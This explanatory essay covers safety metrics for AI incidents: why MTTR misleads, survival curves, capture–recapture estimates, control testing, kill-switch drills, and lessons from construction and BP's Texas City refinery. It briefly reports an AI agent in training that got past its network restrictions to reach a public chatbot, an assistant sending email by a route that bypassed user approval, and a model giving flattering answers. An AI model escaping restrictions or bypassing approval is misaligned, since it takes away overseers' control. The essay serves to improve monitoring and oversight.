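In 2021, Davidovič, a Google engineer, tested how well MTTR detects real improvements in the reliability of online services. *Incident Metrics in SRE* concluded that MTTR and similar statistics are poorly suited to decisions or trend analysis. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. Nash's data in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) cover 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents at three unnamed companies, of which 173, 103 and 609, respectively, were from 2019.

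His simulation worked roughly like this:

1. Draw two groups of incidents at random from one company's records.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%.
3. Compare the two groups' MTTRs.
4. Repeat many times.

The second step guarantees an improvement, so a reliable measure would nearly always show one of about 10%. According to *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), MTTR instead rose in about a third of runs, and in other runs it fell by much more than the true improvement. A manager who had bought a product that shortened every incident could easily have concluded that it made things worse.

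The cause is the long tail of slow incidents. If a few of them land in the improved group by chance, the time they add outweighs the 10% saved on all the others. For example, shortening all twelve incidents above by 10% would save 24 hours in total, while one more incident as long as the longest would add 180 hours.

Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and got much the same result. She runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports about software failures, which had almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations in 2022. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that over half of the incidents appeared to outsiders to end within two hours. In her later talk, Nash describes one company with thousands of incidents whose results were closer to the true 10% but still sometimes wrong.

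Across about 7,000 incidents in the VOID, Nash found no correlation between duration and severity, apart from tiny effects at two companies. In one of her examples, a 116-hour incident at the video company Wistia, staff were updating some logs and weren't very worried. The severity ratings came mostly from companies' own status pages, and the incidents were software failures. In a data leak, an extra hour can clearly do more harm. But the finding is a good reason not to substitute duration for a severity score.

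Nash concludes that organisations should stop using MTTR and study individual incidents instead. If managers want numbers, she suggests counting the people and teams each incident required, or comparing near misses with actual incidents. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck (2025) also warn that MTTR produces "spurious insights and perverse incentives". But MTTR is still in use. In *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum*, a Google podcast recorded at a 2026 conference for reliability engineers, Alexander was upset at "the return of MTTR".

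In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) agrees that the mean should be dropped but still wants to use durations. He uses the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* durations together and takes the *n*th root. For the twelve incidents above it is 5.0 hours, because a very long incident raises it much less than it raises the ordinary mean.

He then asked how many incidents a company would need to detect an improvement. His simulated incidents had a median duration of about 70 minutes, and 5% lasted more than nine hours. He counted a trial as a success if the improved group had a lower geometric mean and the difference was statistically significant.

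| Reduction in every duration | Incidents in each group | Trials that detected it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

To detect a 10% improvement, a company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data from before the improvement and another 40 years from after it. Eighty such companies could collect the same amount in one year. This is why Benninghoff thinks durations are most useful for comparing large groups of organisations.

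By his account, Davidovič had found that the geometric mean worked with 500 or more incidents. Benninghoff's figure of 4,000 is probably higher because his test was stricter. Under his assumptions, a 10% improvement with 500 incidents in each group would lower the geometric mean about 91% of the time, but the difference would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The improvements a single company usually hopes to see are too small to detect in a few hundred incidents, as Davidovič and Nash argue, but a very large improvement is detectable sooner, as Benninghoff argues. Under his assumptions, if all durations halved from one quarter to the next, the invented company, with roughly 60 incidents a quarter, would have about an 85% chance of detecting the change. If it looked only at its dozen or so incidents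 at level 3 or above, the chance would fall to about 25%.

Those figures are probably optimistic for AI incidents. Benninghoff simulated durations with a lognormal distribution, in which their logarithms form a bell curve, but the VOID found that this fits some companies and not others. The simulated incidents are also independent and exactly timed, while the invented company's incidents share causes and sometimes have no known onset. Comparisons between AI companies would have enough data only if the companies used the same clock points, and the two post-mortems show how far apart even one company's dates can be. A company should therefore keep recording durations, stop reporting the mean, and be sceptical of any improvement smaller than about half.

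### Percentiles and open incidents

A percentile is the duration within which a given share of incidents ended, so the 50th percentile is the median. Companies should calculate percentiles separately for each severity level. Suppose four of the twelve incidents were at level 3 or above and took 2, 4, 12 and 180 hours. Their median is 8 hours, while the median of the eight milder ones is 3 hours. Someone who saw only the combined median of 3.5 hours would miss the slow response to the serious incidents.

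With only four serious incidents, the company might as well list all four durations. Percentiles don't solve the problem of small samples. Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile didn't reliably detect a 10% improvement either, so they are better for describing a quarter than for proving a trend.

Open incidents need a different method. Leaving them out makes the company look faster, and treating them as closed today has the same effect. Medical researchers face this problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they use survival curves to deal with it. The usual kind, the Kaplan–Meier curve, estimates the share of incidents that last longer than a time *t*:

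*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) over all containment times up to *t*

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of incidents contained after exactly *i* hours, and *n*ᵢ is the number known to have lasted at least *i* hours. An open incident counts in *n*ᵢ only for values of *i* up to the number of hours it has been open.

Suppose the company compiles its figures while two of the twelve incidents are open, one after 6 hours and one after 180:

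| Hours since detection | Known to have lasted this long | Contained at this point | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 42% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 31% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 21% |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 10% |

At eight hours, only four incidents remain in the calculation, because nobody knows whether the one that has been open for six hours will last eight hours. The curve gives an estimate that 21% of incidents last more than 12 hours. Leaving out both open incidents entirely would have lowered that estimate to 10%.

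The method assumes that an open incident is typical of the others that have lasted as long. This is reasonable if the incident is open only because it began recently, but not if staff remove difficult cases from the register by transferring them to another team. The curve starts at detection because the data leave out undetected incidents. If it started at onset, it would look too good for recent months, since the harms that take longest to discover would still be missing.

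### Harm before containment

Even an accurate duration doesn't show how much harm an incident did. The invented company handles about 18,000 conversations an hour. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 for two hours gives about 360 bad answers, while a fault that affects one in 10,000 for 180 hours gives about 325. If the answers are equally dangerous, the two faults do about the same damage, but the second is 90 times worse when measured by MTTR.

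The company can estimate the harm directly by multiplying the number of conversations in each hour by the share affected in that hour, then adding up the results until containment. It needs a separate share for each hour because the share can change during an incident. Anthropic's first fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model from 5 August until 29 August, when the routine change to how requests were distributed made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, Anthropic sent 16% of the model's requests to the wrong servers.

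Anthropic did not publish the average for the last six days. If it was 8%, half the peak, and traffic was steady, those six days would account for 71% of all affected requests. Detecting the fault a week sooner would then have prevented most of the damage but shortened the incident by less than a quarter. This estimate counts requests rather than people. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some had many, because the system tended to send their later messages to the same place.

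Counting the harm also gives a company credit for partial containment. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions on Sunday night probably reduced the number of flattering answers before the rollback was complete, but the time to full containment doesn't reflect that reduction. If managers judge staff by time to full containment, staff have little reason to apply a quick, imperfect remedy first.

### Timed drills

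Serious incidents are too rare to show reliably how quickly a company can respond, but a company can run drills as often as it likes. An incident in September 2026 shows which intervals a drill should time. An AI agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its network restrictions and started sending questions to a chatbot on the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through to the chatbot. An employee acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff had to stop it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

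The response was excellent by mean time to acknowledge but poor by time to containment, even by the company's own standard. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. If the September alert had that priority, they were about two hours late.

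In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping models across its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the control system itself fails. A response time like this is more useful than MTTR because it describes what the company can do on demand, doesn't depend on which incidents occurred that quarter, and can be checked in a drill.

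The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so they exclude the time staff spend detecting a problem and deciding what to do. In September, the new system could have reduced the two-and-a-half-hour delay to under a minute if staff had decided early and struggled to stop the run, but it would have saved little if they spent most of that time debating whether to stop. The figure also covers research systems, not the public version of ChatGPT. Restoring an earlier GPT-4o in 2025 took around 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep a service with 500 million weekly users stable during the change. A company therefore needs separate drills for stopping a research job, switching off one feature and replacing a public model.

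The invented company could plant a harmless fault in a test version of its chatbot without warning the people on call, and time every stage from onset to containment. Some drills should disable the automatic stop, since that is what failed in September. The company should report the median time, the slowest time and any failures. Even 20 successful drills would leave considerable doubt, because a system that fails 14% of the time would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. The drills have to continue after the first success, because a later software update can break the switch. In September 2026, the governor of California ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works, Stan reports.

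## Measuring whether safety controls work

A timed drill tests one control, the ability to stop a system. Incident rates, severity and durations are outcomes, which depend on luck, use and reporting as well as safety. A company can learn from these outcomes that a control has failed, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

Oil and gas companies call their safety controls "barriers" and try to measure them directly. SPE's *Revised Report From IOGP Focuses on Process-Safety KPIs* describes industry guidance on indicators that "assess the health of barriers" against major accidents. An AI company can measure its filters, approval steps and alarms the same way.

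### A test record for each control

For each control, the invented company could record four things:

- coverage, the share of relevant use that goes through the control
- catch rate, the share of dangerous cases planted by testers that the control stops
- false alarms, the harmless cases it stops
- the recorded incidents that it should have prevented but didn't

Its record on 31 December might look like this:

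| Control | Coverage | Planted cases caught | False alarms | Incidents that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical safety filter | 90% of medical conversations | 190 of 200 in short conversations, 60 of 100 in long ones | 0.5% of harmless medical conversations | 9 (suspected) |
| User's approval before an email is sent | 4 of 5 ways to send an email | 100 of 100 | None | 2 since the fix |
| Alarm for an outdated document index | All indexes | 10 of 10 | 3 in the quarter | 0 since the fix |

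Two email incidents followed a repair that passed every test, and the coverage column suggests why. The testers tried only the four routes that ask for approval, and the assistant could still send email by the fifth, which doesn't ask.

The filter's 95% catch rate in short conversations also overstates how well it works overall. Suppose a fifth of dangerous answers come up in long conversations, where the filter catches 60% of them. The combined catch rate is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. But the filter covers only 90% of medical conversations. If dangerous answers are equally common in the other 10%, it stops about 79% of them in total. About one in five reaches a user, roughly four times the 5% that would get through at a 95% catch rate.

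The false alarm rate should be reported with the catch rate, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every dangerous answer. Of the quarter's 1.2 million medical conversations, a 0.5% false alarm rate on the harmless ones the filter covers means about 5,400 false alarms. Many of the affected users will be annoyed, and a product manager may ask engineers to loosen the filter. That would probably lower the catch rate too, so whoever approves the change should see both figures.

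A catch rate calculated from real use is nearly always too high. It is the number of dangerous answers the filter blocked, divided by the total of blocked answers and known incidents. Most dangerous answers that get through never become known incidents, because the user ignores them or nobody reports the harm.

Planted tests have weaknesses too. If the engineers who built the filter also write the tests, they are likely to leave out the same cases the filter misses, and if the tests never change, engineers can tune the filter to pass them. The company should have other people write the tests, base some on past incidents, and keep some secret from the engineers. It should also test its controls together. Two controls that each miss 10% of dangerous answers would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but they could miss close to 10% if long conversations defeat both.

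### What a quiet period can mean

The outdated document index contributed to six incidents in the 40 days before engineers repaired it on 14 November, and to none in the 47 days after. At the old rate, it would have contributed to about seven. If incidents were independent and people used the index as much as before, the chance of having none at that rate would be about 0.1%, so the repair probably worked.

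Suppose, though, that use of the features that rely on the index fell by four-fifths after the bad publicity. Even if the repair had done nothing, the company would then have expected only 1.4 incidents, and the chance of recording none would be about one in four. The chance would be the same if use stayed level but a redesign hid the complaint button and only a fifth as many incidents reached the register. Zero recorded incidents could therefore mean that the repair worked, that use fell, or that fewer incidents were reported.

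| Possible reason for no incidents | How to check |
|---|---|
| The repair worked | Stop the updates to a test copy of the index and see whether the alarm goes off and the chatbot quotes old documents |
| Few people used the feature | Count the conversations that drew on the index |
| Nobody noticed or reported the failures | Submit test complaints and count how many reach the register |

### Estimating how many incidents the company missed

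The company can also estimate how many incidents are missing from its register. Of this quarter's 60 incidents, staff and internal monitoring found 40, and users or other outsiders reported 30. Ten are on both lists.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, can also estimate the total number of incidents. Biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake. Here, the company had independently found 10 of the 30 incidents that outsiders reported. If the 40 incidents it found are likewise a third of all incidents, the total is 120.

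Chapman's estimator adjusts this calculation for small numbers. With *a* incidents on one list, *b* on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (41 × 31) / 11 − 1 ≈ 115

On this estimate, the company missed about 55 incidents. The usual 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 70 to 160.

The estimate is also very sensitive to errors in duplicate detection. If staff fail to match two of the ten incidents that appear on both lists, the register shows 62 incidents instead of 60, an error of 3%. But the estimate rises to about 140, an error of 22%, because the overlap falls to eight. If staff instead wrongly match two pairs of different incidents, the estimate falls to about 97.

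The biggest assumption is that the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident found by staff is no more or less likely to be reported by outsiders. This is rarely quite true. Serious or conspicuous incidents are easier for everyone to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there were really 270 incidents:

| | True number | Found internally | Reported from outside | On both lists |
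|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conspicuous incidents | 18 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Inconspicuous incidents | 252 | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 270 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The lists are independent within each row, but the totals are the same as the company's, so Chapman's estimator would again give 115. Estimating each row separately gives about 200, which is closer. But the company can do this only if it knows what makes an incident conspicuous. An overlap of two is also a very weak basis for an estimate.

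The overlap is also too large if staff learn of an incident from a user's complaint and then log it as found internally. To prevent this, the register should record who found each incident first and whether the other group found it independently.

The bias can go the other way. If monitoring becomes fast enough to contain some incidents before users notice them, fewer will appear on both lists. If five of the ten shared incidents had never reached the outside list, the estimate would rise to about 177, even though the company's response had improved.

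Neither list includes harms that nobody could notice or connect to the chatbot, so the estimate can't include them either. Conspicuous incidents also tend to appear on both lists. For both reasons, 115 is more likely to be too low than too high.

Reading a random sample of conversations would avoid the independence assumption, but 115 incidents in 40 million conversations is about one in 350,000, so a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. A third source, such as a partner hospital's records, would be more useful because analysts could check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others. The US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife draws on at least ten sources besides its main one, and a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions were reported.

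### Injury rates in construction

Construction companies have long relied on one outcome measure, the total recordable incident rate. It is the number of work injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 full-time employees), counting only those that require more than first aid or lead to time off or restricted duties. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers.

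*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. The paper reports 3.26 trillion worker-hours, but that would require more than 100 million full-time workers throughout the 15 years, so the true figure is presumably in the billions.

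Their best models predicted a company's rate from its past rates in only 2–4% of trials, and the models needed at least 100 months of data to make reasonable predictions. The researchers therefore describe the rate as 96–98% random. This means that past rates are of little use in predicting the next one, but it doesn't mean that safety measures make no difference.

In one of their examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and a company with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. Although the first rate is nearly twice the second, these data don't show that the second company is safer. The 95% intervals are 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, and by the formula used earlier for comparing two rates, the ratio of the first rate to the second could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 4.1. A company would need around 300 million worker-hours to justify reporting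 a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place.

Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths, though deaths are rare enough that the study could have missed a weak one. The finding still undermines the common belief that minor injuries and deaths occur in a fixed ratio, so that reducing one must reduce the other. The injury rate counts a finger that needs four stitches the same as a death, and it leaves out near misses that could have killed someone.

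They conclude that companies should not use the rate to compare contractors, reward managers or judge whether a safety programme works. The Construction Safety Research Alliance, which organised the study, has since published an alternative based on assessing the controls for high-energy hazards.

### The Texas City refinery

The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery also measured the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped through a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

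Refineries distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), managers at one refinery told a visiting senior executive in July 2004 that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. But its process safety was getting worse. From 2002 to 2004, incidents in which material escaped from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year, and the share of process safety actions that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. At the end of 2004, staff had completed only a third of the actions arising from investigations of process safety incidents.

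Some managers saw the danger, and the refinery's 2005 safety plan included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's leaders had considered intervening further but held back because the injury rate had improved.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion, concluded that BP's reliance on injury rates had created false confidence. BP had some better data, but it combined figures from different refineries before they reached senior managers, so the managers' reports didn't show each refinery's performance. The panel also warned that a long period without an accident can make people complacent.

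The invented company could make the same mistake. Its incident rate fell in the quarter when its medical safety filter may have contributed to a death, so a chief executive who saw only the rate would think the quarter was a success.

### The oil industry's four tiers

After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, to develop standard indicators of process safety. The API published the first version as *Recommended Practice 754* in 2010. Now in its third edition, it divides the indicators into four tiers. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from CCPS, a centre run by American chemical engineers, explains how to use them. The last column of the table suggests equivalents for the chatbot company.

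| Tier | What it counts in a refinery | Possible AI equivalent |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as a death or a fire costing at least $100,000 | Incidents at level 4 or 5 |
| 2 | Releases with smaller consequences, such as a recordable injury or a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000 | Incidents at level 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, including near misses | Near misses, and dangerous answers that a filter blocked |
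| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems, such as audits and field observations | Overdue repairs, failed drills and controls that nobody has tested |

The third tier includes events that a built-in filter stops, which the AIID usually wouldn't count. If the filter blocks twice as many dangerous answers this month as last, the model behind it may have become more dangerous, even if no user has been harmed.

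The tiers cover only events that involve the process itself. CCPS's rules exclude a worker's fall from a ladder near a chemical unit unless a chemical release caused it. This avoids the mistake made at Texas City. An AI company should likewise count complaints about rude answers separately from blocked overdose advice, because fewer rude answers would not be evidence that the medical filter works.

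The API intends the first two tiers for public reporting, so their definitions are the same everywhere. Each company defines its own indicators for the other two, which makes them more useful inside the company but unsuitable for comparing companies.

In August 2009, labour representatives withdrew from the committee drafting the tiers, according to an API presentation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepted the standard but noted that the committee had lacked regulators, environmental groups and community leaders. The standard shows that competing companies can agree on what to count, though AI companies have not yet done so. We do not know from this whether the standard has prevented accidents, and better reporting alone would make the counts hard to interpret.

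### How targets and bonuses affect reporting

Any measure based on reported problems can improve because people stop reporting them. In the five years before the explosion at Texas City, the liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of start-ups. Operators didn't report this, and the software that should have recorded it automatically was not fully working. According to the refinery's own safety plan, people were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

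Underreporting is common in fields other than AI. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies, in which the share of workers who had not reported an injury or illness ranged from 20% to 91%. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The lowest figure is for carpenters' apprentices who didn't tell management about an injury, and the highest is for nursing home workers who didn't claim compensation for back pain. Workers' reasons included fear, the effort of reporting, and the belief that injuries were minor or part of the job.

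The evidence that bonuses suppress reports is weak. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found only two studies of whether incentive programmes affect reporting, and neither found a relationship. The report distinguishes programmes that reward low injury rates, like the one at Texas City, from those that reward safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. Experts and industry officials told the GAO that the first kind may discourage reports. Peters and Kosmoski raise a similar concern about bonuses at US coal mines in *Why Miners Report or Do Not Report Safety Relevant Information*.

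Punishment looks more clearly harmful than bonuses. In a survey of 1,020 carpenters' apprentices included in the review by Kyung and colleagues, disciplining injured workers was associated with less reporting. The review's table lists rewards for avoiding injury among the factors associated with more reporting, the opposite of what the experts would expect. One survey can't establish that such rewards help, but it is another reason not to treat the harm from bonuses as proven.

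If a product manager's bonus depends on having fewer than 50 incidents, the manager gains as much by discouraging reports as by preventing harm. De Vesine and Luck list raw incident counts and MTTR among the measures that create perverse incentives. Rewarding staff for finding hazards avoids this problem, although it may encourage trivial reports.

Bonuses can distort measures of a control's condition too. The process safety manager at Texas City linked the fall in completed actions to the removal of that measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have encouraged people to do the work, but it may also have encouraged them to mark unfinished work as complete. A company that wants to reward completed repairs should have someone outside the team check a sample and should count serious repairs separately. Otherwise a team could reach 90% completion by finishing nine trivial actions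 and leaving the medical filter broken.

An unusually low number of reports also deserves investigation. At a Korean semiconductor company, the on-site clinic was managing 445 workers with serious pain in 2016, far fewer than a survey of workers suggested. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* recommends investigating departments with too few cases as well as those with too many.

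### Maturity levels

Maturity models rate how well developed an organisation's practices are. SIM3, a model for teams that respond to computer security incidents, scores more than 40 practices from 0 to 4. A practice scores 0 if it doesn't exist, 1 if people follow it without writing it down, and 4 if senior management has it audited. Maturity models for AI companies tend to use similar questions about policies, responsibilities and monitoring.

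These scores can help a new team notice that it has no one on call at weekends. But there seems to be no good evidence that AI companies at a higher maturity level cause less harm. To test this, researchers would need rates of harm from companies at different levels that define harm in the same way and are similarly good at detecting it. Companies don't publish such figures, and a more mature company would probably find more of its incidents, which would make it look worse.

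The review panel found that BP had internal standards for process safety but no system that ensured refineries followed them on time. Its audits mainly checked compliance and whether legally required management systems were in place, not whether they worked. A refinery could therefore score well on a maturity questionnaire even if its safety systems didn't work. The score is more informative if each high rating requires a recent test result, such as a drill in which the person on call answered and stopped the system.

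A rise in reports can be a sign of progress. Suppose the invented company improves its monitoring and makes complaints easier, and next quarter it has the following results with the same amount of use:

| | This quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found internally | 40 | 60 |
| Reported from outside | 30 | 40 |
| On both lists | 10 | 25 |
| Incidents in the register | 60 | 75 |
| Estimated total (Chapman) | 115 | 95 |
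| Share of estimated total in the register | 52% | 79% |

The register grows by 25% while the estimated total falls. The fall could be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap, or to more dependence between the lists. But the company finds only a third of the incidents that outsiders report this quarter and 25 of 40 next quarter, which is good evidence that its monitoring has improved.

More reports can also be a bad sign. If the extra incidents are mostly at level 4 or 5, or if the filter's catch rate has fallen at the same time, the company should assume the chatbot has become more dangerous until it finds another explanation.

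### A safety dashboard

The company can report its outcomes and the condition of its controls on one page, with separate results for each product so that averaging doesn't hide a dangerous one. CCPS recommends indicators that give the same result when different trained people assess the same event, and that are independent of pressure to achieve a particular outcome. In practice, the people whose work is being measured shouldn't be the only ones who enter the data.

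Without the logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, the causes row would consist largely of guesses.

It is hard to game one measure without affecting another. If staff lower severity scores to avoid escalation, a blind second review can reveal it. If they hide the complaint button, the incident rate falls, but test complaints stop reaching the register. A manager should be suspicious when one measure improves sharply and related measures don't.

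| Measure | Formula | Minimum data | Decision it informs | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | Incidents ÷ relevant use, with an interval | Incidents without duplicates, and use of the feature | Whether to investigate a feature | Discourage reports, or add harmless use to the denominator |
| Severity | Number of incidents at each level, and rate at level 3 or above | Realised and potential scores, and the version of the scale | Whether serious harm needs more attention | Score borderline cases one level too low |
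| Causes | Incidents for each contributing factor, with "unknown" included | Logs, model version, and whether the cause is suspected or confirmed | Which repair to fund first | Split one cause into several, or blame another team's component |
| Duration | Median and slowest time from onset to containment, with open incidents listed | Onset and containment times, and how each was established | Whether to add staff on call or an automatic stop | Start the clock late, or close incidents early |
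| Recurrence after a fix | Incidents with the same cause since the fix ÷ use since the fix | Date of the fix, date each harm began, cause and use | Whether to reopen the repair | Give a repeat incident a new cause |
| Share found internally | Incidents on both lists ÷ incidents reported from outside | Who found each incident, when, and whether independently | Whether to improve monitoring | Log a user's complaint as an internal find |
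| Overdue actions | Unfinished actions past their original deadline ÷ all unfinished actions, by severity | Owner, original deadline and proof of completion | Whether to delay a launch and move staff to repairs | Extend deadlines, or close actions without doing the work |
| Control tests | Planted cases caught ÷ planted cases, with coverage and false alarms | Test cases, dates, and the version tested | Whether a feature can stay on | Use easy tests, or tune the control to known ones |
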